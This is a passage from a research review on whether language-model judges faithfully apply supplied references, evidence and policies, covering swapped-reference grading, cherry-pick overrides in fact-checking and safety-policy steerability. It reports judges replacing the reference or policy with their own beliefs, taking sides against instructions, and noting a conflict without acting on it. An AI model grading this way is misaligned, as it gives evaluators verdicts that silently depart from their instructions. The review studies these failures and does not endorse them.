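| Chain of thought, majority | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped most with random swaps but left a large gap. Chain of thought narrowed the gap for plausible swaps. For random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, most on SciQ, from 48.7 to 66.2, and narrowed it on PopQA, from 27.1 to 15.7.

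The experimenters read 50 cases with random swaps that GPT-4o had judged correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly with chain of thought. In all 50, the written reasoning used outside knowledge to override the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate gave Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. As far as the written reasoning can be trusted, GPT-4o overrode the reference rather than misreading it. The 50 cases can't show how common such overrides are, though, because the experimenters chose only cases in which the verdict had gone from right to wrong.

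Reasoning made GPT-4o worse, although the thinking models did very well. GPT-4o was prompted to write out its steps, whereas the thinking models had been trained extensively to reason before answering. The extra steps gave GPT-4o a chance to detect that the reference was false. Detecting this does no harm if the judge still compares the two answers as instructed, which GPT-5 apparently did nearly every time.

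### Whether rejecting an absurd reference is a mistake

One objection is that GPT-4o's verdict was sensible, since a teacher whose answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would suspect a misprint, and that the study therefore penalises judges for their knowledge. Lee and colleagues reply that they needed artificial swaps to create a controlled conflict, and that a judge in this task should follow the grading instructions whether or not it agrees with the reference.

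The reply is convincing where the instructions are explicit. GPT-4o still had a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ when the direct prompt told it to use only the reference. Plausible swaps, which nobody would dismiss as misprints at a glance, also produced gaps, though mostly much smaller ones. The objection does limit what we can infer from the largest gaps about ordinary grading, where a wrong reference is more likely to be outdated or slightly off than to name an unrelated actor.

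Research on models that answer questions from a text also suggests that they are less likely to follow the text if it is absurd. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), clumsily replacing one name with another signals that the text is implausible, whereas in an earlier experiment models followed fluent false texts 96% of the time.

Judges seem to override ordinary references only rarely. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash by hand and found one in which it had ignored the reference. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was ambiguous, and the candidate had correctly answered a different reading from the one in the reference. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which covers solar-cell research, the stronger judge followed a correct answer key more closely.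 With the key, Claude Opus agreed with the true grades on 99.4% of 4,530 answers, while Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the right ones. All the judges did far worse without the key, so Claude Opus can't have been grading mainly from memory.

In fact-checking, resisting false evidence is part of the job. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked models for a verdict on a claim without evidence and then with it. They measured how often accurate evidence corrected a wrong first verdict (the correction rate) and how often a right first verdict survived falsified evidence (the persistence rate), and combined the two:

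margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

The margin is positive if accurate evidence corrects a model more often than false evidence misleads it. In the Llama-3 family, the margin rose with size, from below zero at 1 and 3 billion parameters to 0.50 at 70 billion. The largest model was better at telling accurate evidence from false. If it had acted on that skill in the swapped-reference study, it would have scored lower.

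Stronger models can still hold on to false beliefs. DeepSeek-V3 had the best margin in Sun and colleagues' main comparison of seven models. Given accurate evidence, it corrected 67% of the wrong verdicts that had varied between attempts, but only 41% of those it had given on every attempt. Keeping the other 59% was a mistake, because the evidence against them was accurate.

### Judging an argument by whether it is true

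In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois asked models to rate how persuasive texts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether a text's claim was true should not have affected its rating. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6 and praised its reliance on evidence, although the text was a single sentence with no evidence. Human raters gave both texts a 1.

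All 15 models favoured claims that agreed with their training. None of the four prompts removed this bias on harmful claims and misinformation, even when the model was told to judge only the rhetoric. The bias did not change consistently with model size. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored negated harmful claims 1.05 points higher than the originals, and Qwen2.5-32B scored them 1.51 points higher, but the gap was nearly the same for Gemma-2-9B (1.86) and Gemma-2-27B (1.82).

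Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that the text lacked evidence but gave it the high score anyway. One text with no supporting evidence scored 6 on the grounds that it was a "generally accepted truth". This is close to what the claim describes, since the judge notes the missing evidence but bases its score on what it treats as generally true. However, it happened in models of many sizes, including small ones.

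The researchers also ran a fact-checking experiment with 11,200 judgments by seven models. Each model received an authoritative-looking document that supported a claim and had to check the claim against it. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9B overrode the document 90% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 89%, Qwen2.5-7B 84%, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3-7B 19%. Four of these models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so size can hardly explain why their rates range from 19% to 90%. As before, whether these overrides were mistakes depends on the task.

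Even if a model overrides documents, its beliefs don't necessarily affect its other judgments. When the models graded essays that were equally well written but reached different conclusions, Gemma-2-9B took off 3.40 points for a harmful conclusion, while Llama-3.1-8B took off only 0.24.

To test whether beliefs caused the bias, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Those two changes are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the model can't have been responding to real facts about him. The experiment shows that a belief added by training can change a judge's scores, but it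 doesn't show that larger models give their beliefs more weight.

Ordinary training can also strengthen the bias. Zahraei and colleagues tested one model, Tulu-3, after each of three training stages. On misinformation, the advantage of the negated claim was 2.44 points after the first stage, which teaches the model to imitate example responses. It rose to 3.29 after the second, which teaches the model to prefer one response over another, and was still 3.14 after the third, which rewards answers that a program can check. Two models of the same size can therefore differ considerably in how much their beliefs affect their verdicts.

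### Flipped labels and later work on model size

The oldest of these experiments count against the claim. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would follow examples that contradicted the meanings of words. A prompt might show 16 favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones labelled "positive", then ask for the label of a new review. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as usual.

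Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. Larger models followed them much more, and the largest followed them most, even though they presumably knew best what "positive" means. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label flipped.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, weakened this ability. With all labels flipped, Google's PaLM got as low as 31%, but none of its instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, fell below chance. This matters because language-model judges are normally instruction-tuned. The loss isn't inevitable, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to an instruction-tuned family. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the ability with extra training that used arbitrary symbols as labels, so a model had to learn their meaning from the examples.

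Later papers disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1 to 2 billion parameters could do so on tasks about understanding a given text. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't. On two sets of film reviews, about 52% of their answers matched the flipped labels, which is roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this isn't further evidence, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

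*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) looked inside four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and separated the influence of the examples from that of the words' meanings. In the smallest model, the meanings had 1.03 times as much influence as the examples, so the two almost cancelled out. In the largest, the meanings had only 0.73 times as much. From the smallest model to the largest, the preference for the flipped label rose from −0.03 to 1.05 on a logarithmic scale, so the largest model was nearly three times as likely to choose that label as the ordinary one. The larger models in this series still knew what the words meant, but the examples influenced them more.

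However, flipped labels differ from a false reference as evidence. Thirty-two consistent examples make it fairly obvious that the words have an unusual meaning in the prompt, whereas a single false reference might be a mistake.

The clearest evidence that larger models replace supplied facts with remembered ones comes from text compression rather than judging. In *When Less is More* (2026), one model compressed a text into a short internal code, and a second model reconstructed the text from it. The texts included false statements, such as one that Einstein was born in France, and the test was whether the false detail survived. At 16-fold compression, accuracy was 82% for a Llama compressor with 3 billion parameters and 65% for one with 90 billion. Qwen compressors scored between 81% and 83% up to 8 billion parameters, then 67% at 32 billion. The larger compressors more often turned unusual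 facts into familiar ones, as when a white strawberry became red. This tendency may not carry over to judging, because compression loses information that the models must then fill in, while a judge still has the whole text.

### When models trust the evidence too much

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend, with larger models deferring more to false legal sources. They asked models multiple-choice questions about European Union law and supplied legal texts they had subtly altered to suggest a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to discount misleading material. Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 13.4% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

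Those two models come from different developers, and the trend mostly disappears within a model family. GPT-OSS scored 13.7% at 20 billion parameters and 13.4% at 120 billion, while Qwen-3 improved slightly, from 17.7% at 4 billion to 20.3% at 8 billion. On medical questions with altered texts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 54.8% and Llama-3.1-8B only 11.9%. The subject evidently matters, and this may be partly because the models know more about some subjects than others. Without any supplied text, GPT-OSS-120B answered 84.1% of the medical questions correctly but only 62.6% of the legal ones, so it had more medical knowledge that could contradict a false text.

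Recent judges can also rely too heavily on the evidence they are given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions they also saw a line from an official-looking record. For 24 replaced standards, the experimenters had removed the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly read "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

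| Judge | From the texts alone | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out from the texts that nearly all of these standards were out of date, yet it accepted the record in 23 of 24 cases. The judge had to infer the replacement from two similar abstracts, which is much weaker ground for doubting a record than knowing that Bing Russell isn't in *The Jungle Book*. When the experimenters presented the line as an unverified note, or warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, but some false alarms also returned. Gemma, the smallest of the four judges, recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

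## Experiments in which the evidence points both ways

In the swapped-reference study, the supplied answer contradicted what the judge knew. Evidence can also contradict itself, and a judge can then set part of it aside without relying on stored knowledge. Xu's *Cherry-pick Override* tests this and is the closest published match to the claim. The judges read evidence that supported two sides and ruled for one, though the two proprietary judges could usually quote both sides when asked. The experiment gives good reason to think that capable judges override evidence they can read, but not that they do so more often than weaker judges.

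### What counts as an error

Xu's judges check a claim against evidence and answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". A judge commits a cherry-pick override when the dataset's label is "conflicting" and the judge answers "supports" or "refutes". Taking a side when the evidence is insufficient is a separate error, because a better search might find the missing evidence but would not help a judge that already has evidence for both sides.

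Most of the experiments use AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checking organisations investigated. Annotators gave each claim a verdict and wrote the evidence as questions and answers. Xu gave the judges this evidence directly, so they could not miss one side because of a failed search. Of the 285 claims, the dataset labels 150 as conflicting, 35 as lacking enough evidence, and 100 as supported or refuted.

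One of the conflicting claims is "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear an N-95 mask for a long time. A panel of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96. Many readers would probably accept that answer, but it is an error because the instructions told the judges to answer "conflicting" when the evidence contains both supporting and refuting elements.

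Another claim was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, the general rule is that it won't, but police in Northern Ireland treat some displays of flags as a matter of public order. One judge answered "conflicting", but the other two followed the general rule and outvoted that judge.

Both verdicts look like abstraction, since they follow the general rule and drop the exception. However, Xu chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how many errors have this form. Some errors don't, including one where there was no general rule to follow. In that case, one sentence described an actor as being of mixed "South Asian" descent, a nearly identical sentence said mixed "Pakistani" descent, and the panel accepted the claim that he was of Pakistani descent.

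### How often judges take a side

The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time: two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and two open-weight models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. The first four columns of figures show how often each judge took a side when it shouldn't have. The last column shows its accuracy on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

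| Judge | Conflicting, AVeriTeC | Conflicting, AVeriTeC, neutral wording | Conflicting, VitaminC-Mixed | Not enough evidence, AVeriTeC | Accuracy, one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 38.0% | 8.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% |

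Mistral Small 4 has the lowest error rate on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, partly because it answers "conflicting" more often in general. It wrongly gave that answer on 18% of the one-sided claims, compared with 4% to 9% for the other three judges.

The ranking also changes with the dataset. Xu built VitaminC-Mixed by joining a sentence that supports a claim to one that refutes it. gpt-oss-120b has the lowest error rate on this dataset, though it had the highest on AVeriTeC. The paired sentences come from Wikipedia articles before and after an edit, so some pairs may record a fact that changed in between. A judge that follows the later version is then right. Xu treats this dataset as a stress test, not as a second estimate of how common the error is.

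The wording of the prompt made a larger difference than the choice of judge. The standard prompt strongly favors the label "conflicting". It lists four situations in which the judge should use that label, forbids "refutes" in those situations, and gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". When Xu replaced it with a neutral prompt that explained each label in a single clause, the judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Xu therefore regards the rates under the standard prompt as lower bounds.

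Part of that rise probably comes from how the prompts define the label. AVeriTeC's full label is "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking", and the standard prompt defines it to include claims that are literally true but leave out important context. A judge that sees only a short description has little reason to label such claims "conflicting". With the neutral prompt, judges also gave the label to fewer one-sided claims, which suggests they used it less in general.

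An intermediate prompt kept a definition and the instruction not to default to "refutes", but dropped the list of situations and the examples. Terra's error rate stayed at 29.3% and Sonnet 5's rose by only 3.4 points, while gpt-oss-120b's rose to 61.7% and Mistral Small 4's to 46.7%. The two proprietary judges could apply the rule from a description, but the open-weight judges needed more help. If anything, this counts against the claim, because the judges that needed less help were probably the more capable ones.

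Judges also took sides when the evidence was insufficient. On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four did so more often than when the evidence conflicted. This makes it harder to treat the error as a response to conflicting evidence, since the judges may be reluctant to leave a claim undecided. Xu mentions, but didn't test, a possible explanation from Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that common training and tests reward guessing because they give an admission of uncertainty no more credit than a wrong answer. If this is right, a judge could disregard half of the evidence without any sycophancy, overreasoning or abstraction.

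### Asking the judge again

To tell whether a judge had overridden the evidence or misread it, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material refutation of it. The prompt didn't mention verdicts, labels or fact-checking. The judge had to quote a passage for each side, and a side without a quotation didn't count.

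Xu set three conditions in advance for trusting this recognition probe. A judge had to recognise the conflict in at least 70% of the conflicting cases it had labelled "conflicting", and report a conflict in fewer than half of the one-sided cases it had judged correctly. It also had to report conflicts at clearly different rates in the cases it got wrong and in those one-sided cases. Terra and Sonnet 5 met all three conditions. gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 recognised only 56% and 54% of the conflicts they had reported earlier, so the probe can't show what they had noticed when they made an error.

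Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of its 44 errors and Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45, quoting both sides each time. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly, so they weren't reporting conflicts regardless of the evidence. About two thirds of the errors therefore look more like overrides than misreadings. The remaining third may not all be misreadings, since Terra also failed to recognise about a fifth of the conflicts it had originally labelled correctly.

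The probe's question about both sides directs the judge's attention to them, so the judge may find a qualification that played no part in its earlier verdict. A larger sample wouldn't remove this weakness. Xu acknowledges that the result shows the judge could recognise the conflict, but not that it did so while deciding.

A judge might also have registered the sentence about lung disease but treated it as too minor to change the answer. That would break the prompt's instructions, but it is a more sensible mistake than ignoring the sentence. The probe covers only "material" support and refutation, which should exclude trivial points, but the judge decides what is material.

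### Evidence on the judge's own list

In a further experiment, Xu made the conflict in the evidence explicit to the judge before it ruled. The judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without giving a verdict. In a new conversation, it then received the claim, the evidence, its own list and the standard instructions. If it took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence, Xu checked whether its list contained evidence for the other side.

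| Judge | Errors without a list | Errors with a list | Errors that contradicted items on the list | The same, as a share of all conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 (67%) | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 (70%) | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 (47%) | 18% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 (35%) | 9% |

When the judge's wrong verdict contradicted the list it had written, the list typically included two items against that verdict. This evidence is harder to dismiss than the recognition probe, because those items were in the judge's prompt when it ruled. The situation is still artificial, since a judge in ordinary use doesn't usually make such a list first.

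The percentages in brackets are shares of each judge's errors. They seem to support the claim, because the proprietary judges had usually listed the contrary evidence when they erred, whereas the open-weight judges mostly hadn't. But a judge that misreads less will have a higher proportion of overrides among its remaining errors. As a share of all the conflicting claims, the proprietary judges' override rates of 12% and 15% fall between the open-weight judges' 9% and 18%. A more thorough judge will also list more contrary evidence and so have more chances to contradict its own list.

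Making a list reduced errors for three of the four judges, but it also introduced new ones. Terra corrected 24 of its 44 errors and made 7 new ones. It also answered "conflicting" on 20 of the 100 one-sided claims, up from 9. Much of its improvement therefore came from answering "conflicting" more often, whether or not the evidence was mixed. gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer errors with no increase in false "conflicting" answers, so more of its improvement was real.

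### Why token probabilities revealed nothing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a judge was undecided between "refutes" and "conflicting", we might expect "conflicting" to have a noticeable probability at the point where the judge wrote "refutes". Xu looked for this in two ways, and neither worked.

The first attempt asked for the verdict as a single letter. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, not the letters for other verdicts, so the probabilities mostly concerned how to format the answer.

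The second attempt used the standard prompt with gpt-oss-120b and looked at the first token of the verdict. In 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge wrongly took a side, "conflicting" wasn't among the twenty most likely tokens.

This near-certainty results from the response format, which required the judge to write one to three sentences of reasoning before its verdict. That reasoning already implied one side, and the verdict token only repeated it. A low probability for "conflicting" at that point is therefore not evidence that the judge never considered that answer.

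The judges' stated confidence was hardly more useful. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it correctly took one. A confidence threshold high enough to block most of the errors would also block many correct verdicts.

The probability test required a different hosting service for gpt-oss-120b, which allowed an unplanned comparison between services. The model, prompt and claims were the same, but the verdict changed on 62 of 279 claims. On the conflicting claims that both services handled, the error rate was 48.3% on the original service and 38.8% on the other. This gap of nearly ten points within one model is a good reason to give little weight to the smaller gaps between judges.

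### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these error rates depend on the dataset being right to label the evidence "conflicting". AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well on verdicts overall, but AVeriTeC doesn't report their agreement on this label separately. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial with 20 claims.

The trial went badly. Two reviewers worked from the same written rules and decided, among other things, whether the conflict in each case should stand. One reviewer picked three such claims, the other picked two, and none of the picks matched. They still agreed on 15 of the 20 claims, because both said no to those 15. Chance alone would produce about that much agreement:

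expected agreement = (17/20 × 18/20) + (3/20 × 2/20) = 0.765 + 0.015 = 78%

The actual agreement was slightly lower, at 75%. In a separate reading, one annotator found that 9 of the 20 claims had no definite condition under which they would be true. Some didn't specify a period, and others depended on an undefined word such as "unfair" or "secure".

Another cross-dataset evaluation, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), also suggests that the label "conflicting" is poorly specified. The systems it tested scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on that label, where 1 is perfect, and annotation problems accounted for most failures on every dataset.

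Xu therefore probably counts as errors some verdicts that a careful person could defend. This affects the overall rates more than it affects the recognition probe, in which the judge itself reported that the evidence had two sides. But even in the probe, the dataset's label determined which verdicts counted as errors.

### Whether larger judges do worse

Xu's four judges can't show how this error changes with capability, because they come from three developers and don't form a series of sizes. Xu also switched off their reasoning or kept it to a minimum where possible. That may matter a good deal, since the models that reasoned before answering were by far the most faithful in the swapped-reference study.

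*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* compares two sizes of Llama on AVeriTeC. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.76 on refuted claims and from 0.49 to 0.64 on supported claims. On conflicting claims, where random guessing scored 0.14, it fell from 0.13 to 0.11, and from 0.10 to zero when the models worked with a keyword-search method. The larger model was much better at recognising one-sided evidence but no better at recognising mixed evidence. The scores don't show whether it took a side in the conflicting cases or answered "not enough information", so they can't serve as rates of cherry-pick override.

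Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters as judges of 300 AVeriTeC claims. They mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims and told the judges to use only what they were given. The smaller judge was right on 186 claims and the larger on 156, mainly because the larger answered "not enough information" 151 times and the smaller 93 times.

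One claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described a pair who received that sentence for a bacon-throwing attack, but didn't name them. The 9-billion-parameter judge accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information" because nothing in the passages linked those names to the event. The dataset counts the larger judge's answer as wrong, but it was the more literal reading of the evidence and, given the instructions, arguably the more faithful one.

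The larger judge was also more cautious when Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. It gave a verdict other than "not enough information" on 21 of the 300 claims, compared with 43 for the smaller judge. If more capable judges tend to set aside the evidence they are given, the larger judge should have been more willing to give a verdict without relevant evidence. The comparison covers only one model family, with reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model.

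On the conflicting claims, the smaller judge was right on 7 of 45 and the larger on 1. This gap is consistent with more capable judges setting aside evidence, but the larger judge may instead have followed its prompt more exactly. Pavlíček and colleagues defined "conflicting" more narrowly than Xu did. Their judges had to answer "refuted" if any part of a claim was false, even if the evidence supported the rest, whereas Xu's prompt labels such claims "conflicting". A judge that followed their prompt exactly would therefore disagree with the dataset on many of these claims.

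### Recognising a conflict without acting on it

In tasks other than judging, some evidence does link model size to recognizing a problem without acting on it. Xu names Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar's *When Facts Change* (2026) as the closest precursor to the recognition probe. In Xu's account, larger models in that study could state that a fact might have changed over time but then fail to use that judgement in their prediction. For example, a model might write that a football club could have a new manager by now, and then name the old one.

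The finding resembles the claim in that the model states a relevant consideration but answers as if it hadn't. However, the model is making a prediction about a changing fact, not ruling on a case. The gap between what models recognise and how they answer could also widen with size even if larger models are no worse at acting on what they recognise. A small model that never raises the possibility of change can't show this gap, even if its predictions are just as outdated. To show that larger models are worse at this, an experiment would have to compare models only on cases where each had recognised the change.

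*Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two personas with conflicting instructions of equal authority. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models called them incompatible or mentioned a tension in 96% of responses. While carrying out an ordinary task, they did so in only 50%, and just 7% of responses stated outright that the personas were incompatible. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between the two conditions, so a model doesn't need to be very capable to have a large one.

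Noticing that a document contradicts what it knows does seem to affect a model's answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly, along with a document arguing for a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, but in those responses all five models were much more likely to keep their original, correct answer.

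In most of the failures, the model followed the document without mentioning a conflict, which Luo and colleagues call silent adoption. In flagged adoption, the model points out the conflict but still follows the document. This was most visible in Gemini and the Qwen models. Flagged adoption resembles Xu's recognised errors, except that here the model follows the evidence instead of ruling against part of it.

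Luo and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with the short justifications they gave to the user. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude noted it more often in its justifications. A model that doesn't mention the conflict in its justification may therefore still have noticed it. This is true even if its reasoning doesn't mention the conflict either, since the models in *Silent Arbitration* could, when asked, describe a conflict they had left out of their answers.

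## Experiments with rules, definitions and past cases

A judge that reads all the evidence correctly can still give an unfaithful verdict if it applies its own standard instead of the one in the prompt. Model judges often do this with safety policies, but in legal cases newer models apply the supplied law more strictly than human judges do. Capability doesn't explain this difference well, and it seems to matter more whether the supplied standard contradicts something the model learned in training.

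### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

Companies use model judges to decide whether requests to a chatbot are safe, and their policies differ. A newsroom, for example, has to write about violence that a general-purpose chatbot might refuse to discuss. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen judges would follow a safety policy when it changed. The judges ranged from Tiny Aya, with 3 billion parameters, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion, and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specifically to judge safety. Each judge read a request and a policy and answered only "safe" or "unsafe".

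The standard policy covers five categories, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. It classifies neutral information about these subjects as safe and more serious material as unsafe. The researchers wrote two altered policies. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. Human annotators had already recorded the category and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under each policy.

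They then measured how often the verdicts changed:

steerability = verdicts that change when the policy changes ÷ all verdicts

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the altered policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges failed to make about two thirds of the required ones.

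Removing the policy altogether changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points. This means that a judge can agree with human annotators without using the policy in its prompt, much as it can pass a benchmark from memory when the supplied context matches what it knows. The result doesn't prove that the judges ignored the standard policy when they had it, because that policy resembles the ones that developers train into their models.

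To check whether the judges could apply an unfamiliar definition at all, Alloula and colleagues wrote an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% when they applied it to texts about sports and school subjects. The judges then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, many of which were harmful but none of which were about sport, so the right verdict was always "safe". Most judges did well on these too, but Tiny Aya and the two Claude models got between 15% and 45% of them wrong, and Nemotron, one of the safety-trained judges, also did badly.

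In another test, the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". Under the altered policies, the judges now changed their verdicts more than twice as often. With the policy on self-harm and sexual content, accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, exactly what the judges scored when sorting by the standard policy. (This measure averages accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.)

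Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, so some of the extra changes must have been wrong. Some of the gain may also come from the sorting prompt's clearer layout. It listed what belonged in each category by topic, whereas the safety prompt described levels of severity and then specified which levels counted as unsafe. Still, the judges could evidently apply much of the new definition when it wasn't labelled a definition of safety, so simple misreading is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

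### New information and new definitions

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges use new facts. They collected 194 English requests that contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, around when the training data for many of the judges ended. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which penalises both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. Similar explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

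The judges kept most of their verdicts even when the explanation was relevant. Alloula and colleagues find this surprising, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since explaining a term shouldn't change a verdict that was already right. The study has no count of how many verdicts should have changed. The judges changed more verdicts on requests with rare words, where they presumably knew less, as a sensible reader would.

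The paper describes both experiments as a kind of Bayesian updating, in which a judge with a strong prior changes its view only a little. That description fits the slang experiment, because an explanation of the slang is evidence about what a request means. It doesn't justify the judges' response to a new policy, because the policy is authoritative for the task, as a reference answer would be.

Some rigidity can be useful, though, because a judge that accepts any definition will also accept one that an attacker has inserted into the prompt. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may deliberately make safety judges hard to redirect. Anthropic might well prefer that Claude call a harmful request unsafe even when the policy it is given is about ball sports. But a company that wants its own policy applied still gets the wrong verdicts, and may not notice.

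The study gives little support to the idea that stronger judges are more rigid. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, although both were leading models released in 2025. On the ball-sports test, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, the smallest judge, all had trouble. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The study doesn't properly test the effect of size, since its thirteen judges don't include one family at several sizes, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude suggests that a developer's training choices matter a good deal.

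### The letter and the spirit of a guideline

A judge can also follow a written standard so closely that the verdict seems perverse. For example, a judge might have guidelines for finding false claims about one topic, but be given a response about another. It might note that the response fails to answer the user, but still pass it because it contains no false claims about the first topic.

This is the reverse of the loan case, where the judge passed a false answer because the assistant was "generally honest". Here the judge has a sound opinion of its own but doesn't let it decide the verdict. The verdict is correct if the researcher wants to measure how often a model makes false claims, but the guidelines are wrong for measuring how often it fails its users. A third label, such as "didn't address the topic", would let the researcher count the two separately, though no set of labels will cover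 every case.

The true failure rate may not lie between the rates found by a literal judge and a purposive judge, which asks what the rule was for. It would if the literal judge erred only by missing failures that the rule didn't mention, which would make its rate a lower bound, and the purposive judge erred only by failing too many responses, which would make its rate an upper bound.

The lower bound is guaranteed only if every response that breaks the rule's wording also defeats its purpose. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses defeat the purpose, and that 60 of those break the wording. If no other responses break it, a literal judge reports a failure rate of 6%, below the true 10%. But harmless responses can break the wording too, such as one that quotes a false claim in order to correct it. If 70 harmless responses do so, the literal judge reports 13%, which is too high.

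The upper bound is weaker still, because a purposive judge overestimates the failure rate only if it tends to find fault where there is none. A judge that understood the purpose perfectly would report the true rate, 10%. A judge that excuses real failures, as the loan judge did, also reasons from something broader than the text, but the failure rate it reports is too low.

Valid bounds need a different count. A researcher could ask separately whether each response breaks the wording and whether it defeats the purpose, then count the responses that do both and those that do either:

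failures on both counts ≤ true failures ≤ failures on at least one count

In the example, this gives 6% and 17%, with the true 10% in between. The formula assumes that the judge answers both questions correctly, and misreadings could move either figure in the wrong direction.

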